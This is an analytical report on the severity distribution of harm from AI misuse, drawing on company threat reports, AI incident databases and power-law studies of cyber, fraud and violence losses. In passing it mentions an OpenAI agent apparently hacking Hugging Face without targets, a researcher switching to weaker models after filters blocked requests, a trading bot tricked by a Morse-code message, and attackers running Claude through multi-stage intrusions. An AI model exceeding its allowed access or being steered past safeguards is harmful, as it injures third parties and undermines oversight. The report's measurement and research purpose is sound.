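Alibaba accounts for about 80% of the 190 million exchanges, but part of this concentration comes from differences in the length of the periods. Alibaba's total is more than 12 times DeepSeek's, while its daily average is only about twice as high. Across the five labs, the largest total is almost 400 times the smallest, and the largest daily average is about 80 times the smallest.

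How much harm these exchanges did is also debatable. Anthropic is the injured party and competes with the labs it accuses, so it has a commercial reason to stress the damage. Its safety argument is that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, even if the copied exchanges contain little about weapons or hacking. If so, the harm will come from what people later do with the copies, which nobody has measured. OpenAI has drawn attention to similar campaigns since early 2025, and the February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers distillation.

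Distillation would distort any statistic that counted each exchange as one harmful interaction. The fake dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and the distillation exchanges outnumber them by 80 to 1. Individually, many of these exchanges look like ordinary programming work. The accounts don't stand out much either, because Alibaba's campaign spread its traffic across more than 3,500 of them at its peak, when it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account.

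Accounts are a poor proxy for operations because the number of accounts per operation varies so much. Alibaba used thousands, a person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29, and the Malian platform used one. Another account belonged to a reseller who passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so banning or scoring that account would have treated them all as one person.

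### Biological research with no known harm

That reseller's account appears in one of five biological cases that Anthropic describes. Three involved research on dangerous viruses and two involved venoms and toxins. The work in all five could serve medicine as well as weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it reports no injury, release or attack.

The potential severity is very high. One researcher was planning work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, and the death toll is limited mainly because they don't yet spread easily from person to person. Such research can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also lead to a laboratory accident or give an attacker useful knowledge.

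Claude's contribution to the bird flu project was probably small. Anthropic's filters blocked the riskiest requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. The company judges that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the reseller's case, a customer used the stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

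These cases rank lowest in the report by realised harm and highest by potential harm. To compare them with the data thefts on one scale, an analyst would need the probability that Claude's help leads to an outbreak that would not otherwise have happened. For an outbreak that would kill 10 million people, help that adds one in a billion to the probability causes 0.01 expected deaths, and help that adds one in 100,000 causes 100. Nobody can currently tell which of those probabilities is closer to the truth, so a tail fitted to potential harm would depend mostly on which one the analyst chose.

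### A risk score that stops at 100

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to a distribution, because it gives risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose these from a larger set of banned accounts, whose size it doesn't give, because it knew enough about them to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Accounts that did more probably left more detail behind, so the sample may lean towards busy attackers.

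The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three components: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential impact. The average was 46.8. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think more attackers are using Claude inside networks they have already broken into, although they say better detection may explain part of the rise. Either way, the change describes the middle of the distribution, because a few extra points per account could push the majority across the medium-risk line without the worst attack becoming more harmful.

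A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100. Its operators broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 techniques, while the median account used 16. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many as the campaign, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. Attackers' skill made little difference to the number of techniques they used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

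Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any factor makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition to avoid this. In their example, a beginner who is experimenting gets the model to produce a program that could spread between computers by itself. The beginner has no malicious intent, so a multiplied score would be zero. A safety team would still want to know about this case, and about a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victims yet. Addition gives both cases a score above zero. As Guru and colleagues acknowledge, the drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

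Addition also compresses differences. If each of three factors can range from 1 to 100, their sum ranges from 3 to 300, a factor of 100, while their product ranges from 1 to 1,000,000. Damage is often closer to the product, since the loss from an attack depends on how many systems it reaches, how many records each one holds and what each record is worth.

The 100-point ceiling compresses the extremes further, because a campaign that does a thousand times more damage than one scoring 100 also scores 100. The average score is 46.8, so the highest possible score is about 2.1 times the average, and the worst 1% of accounts can't hold more than about 2.1% of all the points. Under an exponential distribution, they would hold about 6%. The scores would look thin-tailed even if one of the 832 accounts had caused nearly all of the damage.

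The strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4, less than 10 points above the overall average. A 10-point gap on this scale might correspond to twice the damage or a thousand times as much. The score can still help a company decide which accounts to look at first, as its designers intended.

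### From notable cases to a tail

The six operations in the first table have uncapped outcomes that vary widely, but this doesn't establish a heavy tail because of how Anthropic selected the cases. It says that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases show that large operations exist. To know whether those operations account for most of the harm, we would also need to know about all the others.

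A report on only the worst cases doesn't show what share of the total harm they caused. For example, two hypothetical companies each ban 10,000 accounts in a year and publish identical reports on the five worst, which together stole 30 million records. At the first company, the other 9,995 accounts stole 100 records each, so the five worst stole about 97% of the total. At the second, the others stole 100,000 records each, so the five worst stole about 3%.

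The range of the counts might offer a way round this problem. Among 10,000 cases with exponential severity, the largest is typically only about 1.3 times the fifth largest, because the extremes of a thin tail lie close together. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1.1, it is typically between six and seven times the fifth largest. Among the five operations in the table with counts of people or records, the largest count is 1,000 times the smallest, which seems to show that the tail is heavy.

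However, a spread this wide is weak evidence of a heavy tail. The five largest cases from a single power law would typically differ by a factor of 1,000 only if the exponent were about 0.3, which is a far heavier tail than wealth or city sizes have. A likelier explanation is that these aren't the five largest cases of any one kind of harm. Anthropic picked some of them for their novelty, and they mix fraud, theft and surveillance, which operate on very different scales. Several kinds of harm, each with a thin tail, could produce the same table.

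Novelty also explains why the main case in the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is an attack by Russian-speaking hackers, which Google's analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the stolen data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites, but gives no number of victims or records. The attack would have been news even if it had done very little damage. Google's trend figures don't measure damage either. Google counted 22 previously unknown software flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, but a flaw that disrupted one firm for an afternoon counts the same as one that exposed a million people.

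Company reports can also miss the worst cases. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found the automated attack through a server the hackers had left exposed. More careful attackers are less likely to end up in a report. Google's analysts say that the current automated tools "trade stealth for velocity", and they expect later versions to be harder to spot. A report on malicious use may also exclude harm that involves no malicious user. Otto mentions an incident in the summer of 2026 in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, apparently without aiming at particular targets.

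Companies also change the distribution of harm by acting on the misuse they find. Anthropic stopped several propaganda campaigns before they had built an audience, and nobody knows how large they would have become. The tail observed after moderation could therefore be much thinner than the tail of what attackers attempt. Only one of the malicious operations, a distillation case, used Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, so these outcomes may also be a poor guide to the harm such models could do if misused.

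The reported damage also includes harm that would have happened without AI. Groups like ShinyHunters stole and extorted before they had AI, and some of the thefts in the table would have happened anyway. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, assumes that every attacker now uses AI in some way. If he is right, the damage from AI-assisted attacks is close to the damage from all cyberattacks, and we can only tell what the models changed by measuring uplift, the difference AI made to the attacks. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it doesn't convert the result into victims or money.

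AI could add both small and large harms to the distribution. Anthropic argues that automation lowers an attacker's costs while "leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged", which makes smaller targets worth attacking. That would add many small harms and reduce the largest harms' share of the total. But the political hacker in the table, working alone, broke into at least 14 organisations in a campaign that would previously have needed a team. If more people can run campaigns of that size, there will be more of them. We can't tell from a collection of case studies which effect is stronger. Automation also isn't a reliable sign of severity, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

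### What a company would have to publish

To settle the question, a company would have to publish outcomes for every malicious operation it confirmed in a given period, or for a random sample plus every case above a stated size. It would need to group accounts by operator, so that 29 accounts run by one person count once and a reseller's customers count separately. It would also need to measure outcomes in common units, such as money lost or people affected. Unknown outcomes need their own category, because recording them as zero would make harm look rarer and milder than it was.

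A company could do this without identifying victims by reporting how many operations fell into each tenfold band: 1 to 9 people affected, 10 to 99, 100 to 999 and so on. If severity followed a power law with an exponent of 1.1, each band would hold about a thirteenth as many cases as the band below it. If severity followed an exponential distribution, bands above about ten times the average would be almost empty. The company would also need to report the actual total for the top band, since a label like "over a million" hides how large the worst cases are, as does a score that stops at 100.

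Anthropic probably has part of this already. The score for each of the 832 accounts includes an assessment of impact. Publishing the victim counts behind that assessment, where investigators know them, would be more informative than the score. The company would also have to say how many accounts it banned in total and estimate how many it missed.

Even complete records from one company might leave a wide margin of error. The standard estimate of a tail exponent α from k large cases has a standard error of about α/√k. With 100 large cases and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% range is about 0.9 to 1.3. If the exponent is 1.3, the worst 1% of cases account for about a third of all harm. If it is 0.9, the average harm per case is infinite unless something limits the largest case.

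Companies could narrow that range if they pooled their records and matched those from operators who use more than one model. They already share some information case by case. For example, Anthropic found a propaganda operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

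## Can the tail be read from AI incident databases?

Public incident databases avoid the main weakness of the threat reports, because no single AI company chooses what goes into them. But they have their own selection problem, because they can include only harms that somebody has made public.

### Three collections

People submit news stories, court filings and other sources to the AI Incident Database, and editors file each one under an existing numbered incident or a new one. The harm need only be alleged, and near misses count. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Ordinary inconvenience, such as a service outage, doesn't qualify. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

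The standard entry in the AI Incident Database has no field for severity. The database has an older severity rating, but only for a small set of incidents, including 19 rated minor, 12 moderate and six severe. This rating mixes actual harm with near misses, since "moderate" can mean that people were injured or nearly injured.

The OECD's monitor relies on news alone. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out the incidents and hazards. Another model then rates each one's severity from three of the articles. According to the OECD, this happens when the entry is added, usually within days of the event, so a loss that emerges weeks later may never change the rating. In mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. One of the newest was about an experiment in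 which simulated AI agents developed their own shorthand.

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), adds severity ratings to the entries in the AI Incident Database. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to *How is AI harming us?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates its severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of 13 categories, such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy.

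### Ten incidents at the top of the scale

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by severity, using the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026. Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 were rated 1 for direct financial harm and only ten were rated 5.

The ratings don't show how much of the financial harm those ten incidents caused. If a 5 is five times as bad as a 1, the ten incidents account for 4% of the combined harm from incidents rated 1 or 5. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below it, they account for 99%. Nothing in the data establishes how much worse each level is than the one below it, so Giudici and colleagues use the ratings only to rank incidents. The model also rates every incident in every category, so many of the 1,166 incidents rated 1 for financial harm probably had nothing to do with money.

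Giudici and colleagues also calculate concentration indices, which measure how unevenly the incidents fall across the five ratings and are easy to mistake for top shares. Environmental harm ranks first on both of their main indices because almost every incident has the same environmental rating, negligible, not because a few disasters did most of the damage. It scores 0.461 on one index, and would score 0.462 if every incident had the same rating.

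Mistaken ratings matter most at the top of the severity scale, where there are few incidents. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human reviewer's. If ten incidents rated 3 or 4 for financial harm belonged at 5, the number rated 5 would double. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since reported that its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is reassuring about the model, but it also means that experts disagree. Mylius adds that the levels aren't equivalent across categories, so a 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical injury can't be placed on one scale of harm.

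### Who gets hurt in generative AI incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. For each incident, two of the researchers recorded who was harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed.

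Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%. Questionable collection or use of data by developers contributed to 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and false statements by a model to 56. Only 19 involved a system misbehaving because of adversarial prompts. The most common category of harm was loss of autonomy, which includes impersonation.

Most incidents hurt people or organisations that hadn't used the system, such as someone whose face appeared in a fake video. In all but one of the autonomy cases, the victim wasn't the user. But Velázquez and colleagues had found that most victims in 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds were dealing with the system directly. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI.

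These figures cover much more than language models. The system produced text in 219 of the 499 incidents, and images, video, audio or a mixture in the rest. Li and colleagues didn't grade severity, and when a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered significantly. That is reasonable in a catalogue of risks, but a severity estimate based on such codes would be too high.

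### RealHarm's 68 conversations

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked only at chatbots and similar text systems. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 problematic conversations whose text was largely public. They traced 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults. Misinformation was the most common hazard, at 33%, followed by replies that didn't fit the conversation, at 12%.

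The 15% for abuse is consistent with the 40% that Li and colleagues found for malicious use, because Le Jeune and colleagues counted harm to the organisation running the chatbot. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing email, they wouldn't count it, because the victim is somebody else and the conversation stays private. The abuse in RealHarm includes cases where users manipulate a company's chatbot into breaking its own rules.

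Le Jeune and colleagues graded severity as low, medium or high based on the damage to the business. Bad coverage in major international media is enough for a "high", so the publicity that gets a case into the collection also raises its grade. Damage to reputation was the main harm in 87% of cases. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases, one of which was a factual error by Google's Bard chatbot in a promotional video that contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Measured in dollars, the harm in this case would probably exceed that in all the others combined, although the false answer did its viewers little harm.

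OpenAI's moderation tool, which researchers also used on the public chat logs, flagged only eight of these 68 conversations. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, flagged 61 when given a description of the hazards. Low rates of flagged messages in ordinary traffic are therefore a poor measure of harms such as misinformation.

### How reporting distorts the top share

Someone who loses $100 to a scam may not tell anyone, while a company that loses $1 million may have to tell its insurer, the police and its shareholders. In the invented example below, losses come in three sizes, each size accounts for a third of the damage, and larger losses are more likely to reach the database.

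| Size of loss | Cases that occur | Total damage | Chance of being recorded | Cases recorded | Recorded damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000,000 | $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | $100 million | 1 in 100 | 100 | $1 million |
| $1 million | 100 | $100 million | 9 in 10 | 90 | $90 million |

An analyst who sees only the 200 recorded cases would get three important figures badly wrong.

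| Measure | All cases | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $297 | $455,005 |
| Share held by million-dollar losses | 33% | 99% |
| Share held by worst 1% of cases | 67% | 2% |

In the records, the average harm looks about 1,500 times more severe than it is, but harm also looks much less concentrated. The worst 1% of all cases are the 10,101 largest, which include every loss of $10,000 or more. The worst 1% of recorded cases are two losses of $1 million each, and the database holds 88 others of the same size. Very large losses don't stand out in the database because nearly all the small cases are missing.

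When reporting rises more gently with severity, the worst cases' share of recorded harm can be too high instead. Suppose severity follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, and a harm ten times as bad is about 2.5 times as likely to reach the database. The chance of being recorded then grows as severity to the power of 0.4, which lowers the apparent exponent to 1.1. The worst 1% of recorded cases hold about 66% of the recorded harm, while the worst 1% of all cases hold 22% of all harm. The exponent drops this way only while the chance of being recorded is well below 100%. This bias can exaggerate a heavy tail but can't create one, because an exponential distribution would still have a thin tail under it.

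Even if a database misses small cases, an analyst can estimate the tail by studying only harms above a certain size, provided nearly all of those become public. That may be true of mass shootings, but it is less likely for espionage or corporate fraud, which can be enormous and still stay secret.

### Harms that never become entries

AI's role is probably harder to notice in harms from text than in harms from fake images or video. A fake video of a celebrity promoting an investment looks suspicious, but a well-written phishing email looks like any other email, so the victim may report the theft without suspecting that a model helped. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. That share may depend as much on how easily people recognise AI's involvement as on how much harm these systems do.

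Scattered harms are also hard to record as events. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study as an "issue", not an incident, if it reports a pattern without identifying individual events. That rule would probably apply to the Vanderbilt review of psychosis, which counted 28 patients whose symptoms a chatbot seemed to have worsened. These patients might then add nothing to the incident count, although each may have suffered more than many people who have an entry.

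The database's contents also depend on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed local reports about fake election videos and then searched for older ones. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news.

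### One victim or thousands

Some of the new entries include a sum of money in their titles. The seven below range from one person's loss to the takings of whole criminal networks.

| What the entry covers | Sum in the title |
|---|---|
| Cloned voice of a relative, one victim in India | About $2,000 |
| Cloned voice of a daughter, one target in the United States | $13,000 |
| Fake video of a YouTube star, one victim in Canada | $14,000 |
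| Fake video of a financial journalist, one victim in Britain | £140,000 |
| Trading bot tricked by a message in Morse code | $200,000 in tokens |
| Fake video of Canada's prime minister, one victim in Canada | Nearly $1 million |
| AI platform used by scam networks | $75 million in proceeds |

The largest entry covers everyone the networks defrauded, while most of the others cover a single victim. This makes the tail look extremely heavy, with one entry accounting for about 98% of the total. If the networks' victims lost $14,000 each on average, that entry would represent more than 5,000 people. The OECD similarly has one entry for a face-search company that left more than 9 million images of faces exposed.

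Some events appear more than once. Atherton and McGregor allow separate entries for a campaign and for a notable event within it, so adding up the entries could count the same damage twice. In the OECD's monitor, late news coverage can make one event appear as two.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) tried to remove such duplicates. The researchers pooled records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD, and used a language model to group those describing the same incident, which left 1,901 incidents. They instructed the model to keep records apart when in doubt, because erasing an incident through a wrong merger would be worse than leaving a duplicate. That is sensible for a catalogue, but duplicates among the largest cases can badly distort a tail. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. If three records of that case stayed in the data,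 total losses would be overstated by $51.2 million.

### Fields that would make the records usable

AI incident databases are good evidence that particular harms have happened, but they can't show what share of all harm the worst cases cause. Even in a biased collection, the largest well-documented case of a kind of harm shows that it can get at least that bad. The records also show that many victims never used the system that hurt them, so a company that waits for complaints from its users won't hear about them.

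To estimate that share, researchers would need a few more facts about each entry:

- The loss in dollars, deaths, injuries or people harmed, with a range where the figure is uncertain. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats some uncertainty about the extent of harm as unavoidable.
- The number of people harmed, separate from the number exposed to a risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has offered counts of both, with cut-offs at 1,000 and 1 million people, but an exact estimate would be more useful than a cut-off.
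- Whether the entry covers one victim, one event or a whole campaign, with links to any entries that overlap with it.
- Whether the harm happened, nearly happened or was only possible.
- Who brought the case to light, and how long after the event.

The last of these would help researchers estimate how many similar cases go unrecorded. In the invented example, a researcher who knew the reporting rates could reconstruct the full distribution, counting each recorded $100 loss as 100,000 real ones. The result would still be rough, because the database could easily have recorded 7 or 13 of the $100 losses instead of 10.

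If two databases collected their cases independently, researchers could also use the overlap between them to estimate how many cases both had missed. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD's database both depend heavily on the news, so they tend to include the same cases and miss the same ones. An estimate based on their overlap would be too low, especially for harms that victims keep quiet.

Wei and Heim discuss combining mandatory reports above a threshold with a voluntary channel for other cases. The mandatory reports matter more for measuring the tail. If companies had to report every harm they knew of above, say, $1 million, the record of the largest harms would be much closer to complete, and the missing small cases would matter less. The record would still omit harms that companies never discover.

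## What do losses from cyberattacks, fraud and violence suggest about severity?

Criminals who use language models still cause harm through cyberattacks, fraud and violence. Researchers measured the harm from these crimes in stolen records, dollars and deaths long before chatbots existed. If a model mainly helps with preparation, the harm from misuse should have roughly the same tail as the harm from the crime itself. This argument is indirect, but the severity of these crimes is better documented than the severity of harm from language models. The argument doesn't cover harms that have no counterpart among these crimes, such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusion.

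### How researchers fit a tail

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) set out the standard procedure for fitting a power law in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Real data rarely follow a power law over their whole range, so the analyst first chooses a threshold, x_min, above which the power law applies. If the threshold is too low, smaller cases that don't follow the power law distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few cases remain for a reliable fit. Clauset and colleagues try many thresholds and keep the one that brings the fitted curve closest to the data above it.

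The next step is to estimate the tail exponent by maximum likelihood, which means finding the α that makes the observed data most probable. For n cases above the threshold, the answer is

α = n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)].

Suppose the threshold is $1 million and there are three losses above it, of $2 million, $4 million and $8 million. The logarithms add up to 4.16, so α is 3/4.16, or 0.72. (Three cases are far too few for a real estimate.)

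The formula gives an exponent for any data, even people's heights, so the analyst has to test the fit. To do this, the analyst simulates thousands of data sets from the fitted power law and fits a new power law to each. The p-value is the fraction of simulated data sets that match their own curve worse than the real data match theirs. A high p-value means the power law is plausible, and Clauset and colleagues reject it at 0.1 or below.

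*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examines thefts from cryptocurrency systems and treats a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation of a power law. On the usual reading of the test, such a low value is strong evidence against one. The test is easy to misread because many researchers are used to low p-values supporting their hypothesis. The paper also reports that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses, a figure that doesn't depend on which curve fits.

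Finally, the analyst checks whether another distribution would make the data more probable, and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the first test. The power law fit clearly better than the alternatives in only one data set, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, and they could rule out the lognormal in only one data set.

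Small samples make it especially hard to tell a power law from other distributions. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, a power law was typically a plausible fit to all three. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the tail of a power law is a straight line, while that of a lognormal bends gently downwards. The bend is clearest among the largest cases, and a sample of 100 has only a handful of those.

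### Exponents for hacking and violence

The table below gives exponents for two kinds of cyber harm and three records of violence. The figure for stolen records comes from *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019). *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims to find cyber events that hit at least two organisations, and measured each event by its number of victims. The terrorism figure comes from *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012). The two war figures come from one of the 24 data sets and from a longer history in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015). Where a source gives the exponent of the density curve, the table shows that exponent minus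 one.

| Measure of severity | Cases | Tail exponent α | A tenfold larger event is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records stolen per US hack since 2014 | 167 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| Victims per multi-victim cyber event, 2020–2024 | Over 150 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| Battle deaths per war relative to population, 1816–1980 | 115 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Deaths per conflict, AD 1–2015 | 565 (331 in the fitted tail) | 0.67 | 4.6 |
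| Deaths per deadly terrorist attack, 1968–2007 | 13,274 (tail starts at 10 deaths) | 1.4 | 25 |

Four of the five exponents are below 1, and a pure power law with any of those four has an infinite average and a much heavier tail than the 80/20 rule. The terrorism exponent implies a thinner tail than the 80/20 rule, but still an infinite variance.

None of these results proves that the tail is a power law. For US hacks, a lognormal and a power law with a maximum size fit about equally well, and both fit better than a power law with no maximum. Henderson and colleagues found that a lognormal fitted their events slightly better than a power law, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The lognormal also remains plausible for terrorism and the 115 wars. All the plausible curves allow for events far larger than the typical one, so the uncertainty is mainly about how often the very largest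 occur.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) concluded in *Hype and heavy tails* that the sizes of data breaches follow a lognormal distribution, after testing more than 20 distributions on 2,253 US breaches and rejecting all the others. Their data came from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit whose later records also supplied much of the data for Wheatley and colleagues. The two teams reached different conclusions partly because Edwards and colleagues fitted breaches of every size, while Wheatley and colleagues fitted only large ones. Even in Edwards and colleagues' study, the largest breaches departed from the lognormal. A fit to the large breaches is more useful for judging the worst cases, although it rests on far fewer breaches.

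The teams also disagree about whether the tail is changing. Edwards and colleagues found no growth in breach sizes over ten years. Wheatley and colleagues separated outside hacks from lost laptops and accidental leaks, and found that the exponent for hacks fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) reported an exponent of 0.7 for personal identities lost per event, which agrees with the earlier value. If the change was real, an exponent can halve within a decade, so applying any historical figure to AI calls for caution.

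### From stolen records to dollars

A breach of 100 million records rarely costs 100 times as much as a breach of one million. Suppose breach size, measured in records, has tail exponent α, and cost grows as size to the power of β. The chance that cost exceeds y is then the chance that size exceeds a multiple of y^(1/β), so cost has tail exponent α/β. When β is below 1, this exponent is larger than α, which means cost has a thinner tail than size.

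Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of β, 0.76 from breaches of moderate size and 0.3 from data that include larger breaches. Dividing 0.35 by these gives tail exponents for cost of about 0.46 and 1.17. If the exponent is 0.46, the average cost is infinite unless something caps the cost of a breach. If it is 1.17, the average is finite and the worst 1% of breaches account for about half of the total cost.

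Costs grow more slowly than the number of records breached, partly because people notice a huge breach quickly and criminals need time to exploit so many identities. Surveys put the average cost at $148 per record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, while media reports suggest $1 to $5 per record for breaches above 50 million. Using figures like these, Wheatley and colleagues roughly estimate that moderate breaches cost US firms $42 billion a year and large ones $10 billion. Moderate breaches could therefore account for most of the money lost, even if a few huge ones account for most of the records. These estimates leave out much of the cost to society, such as the time people spend recovering from identity theft.

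Police data also suggest that financial losses have a thinner tail than the number of records stolen. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed a database of more than 200,000 cybercrime complaints to the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces. It found that losses were heavy tailed but had a finite average, which implies a tail exponent above 1. The Gendarmerie mainly covers rural areas and the outskirts of cities, so its files probably contain few of the largest corporate losses.

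### Losses from fraud

The most detailed figures on fraud concern business email compromise, in which criminals trick an employee into sending them the company's money. Simpson and Moore, in *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise*, studied nearly nine months of reports to the FBI in 2017. Criminals took $480 million in 4,166 successful thefts. Thefts above $1 million made up 1.4% of the cases and 31% of the money.

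Simpson and Moore tried to fit a power law, a lognormal and two other distributions, and rejected all four. Under a power law, the share of thefts above a threshold would fall by the same factor each time the threshold rose tenfold. In their data, about 81% of thefts exceeded $10,000, about 21% exceeded $100,000 and 1.4% exceeded $1 million, so the share fell by a factor of about 4 and then by a factor of about 15.

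The lognormal fits better. The median theft was $35,000 and the average was about $115,000. In a lognormal with that median and average, the largest 1.4% of thefts would account for about 26% of the money stolen. The lognormal still fails the test, because with more than 4,000 cases even a modest mismatch is statistically significant. This kind of fraud therefore seems to be concentrated, but less so than stolen records or war deaths.

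Attempted fraud was more concentrated than successful fraud. Banks and victims blocked or recovered another $881 million, and attempts above $1 million made up 2.2% of the blocked cases but more than two thirds of that money. Simpson and Moore suggest that very large transfers may attract attention. Attempts above $1 million succeeded less often, at 45% compared with 53% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

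Losses from other frauds build up through repetition. In one study of scammers' own records, victims of sweepstakes and lottery mailings lost about $23 per incident on average, no matter how many times they had already been scammed, according to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. The most frequent victims also responded at shorter and shorter intervals. Losses could therefore have a much heavier tail when measured per victim than when measured per payment.

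### What produces heavy tails and what limits them

Multiplicative growth is one common cause of heavy tails. Companies tend to grow by a percentage of their current size, which produces a lognormal spread of sizes, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that the number of customer records grows in proportion to company size. Maillart and Sornette similarly explain their exponent of 0.7. They found that the largest possible loss grows as an organisation's size to the power of 1.3. Since organisations' sizes roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 1, losses should have an exponent of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, by the α/β rule.

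Shared software lets one failure affect many organisations. Henderson and colleagues cite CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update disrupted many customers at once in 2024.

Damage from attacks that spread by themselves can follow a power law even if every target is identical. Suppose the damage from an outbreak doubles every hour and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping it each hour. Half of the outbreaks reach twice the starting damage, a quarter reach four times, and so on, which is a power law with α = 1. In general, α equals the rate at which defenders stop outbreaks divided by the rate at which outbreaks grow.

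*A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) uses a standard model of infectious disease to simulate cyber outbreaks in a group of insured companies. The tail of the insurer's losses becomes thicker as outbreaks become more severe. Even when outbreaks occur on average once in about 1,000 days, losses over 100 days can reach about €180 million, or roughly four days of the companies' combined revenue.

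Violence needs a different explanation, because terrorist attacks seldom spread like computer worms. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) analyses a model in which groups of attackers merge and break apart, leaving many small groups and a few large ones, and larger groups carry out deadlier attacks. The model can reproduce the observed pattern, but other models can too, so the match is only weak evidence that the mechanism is right.

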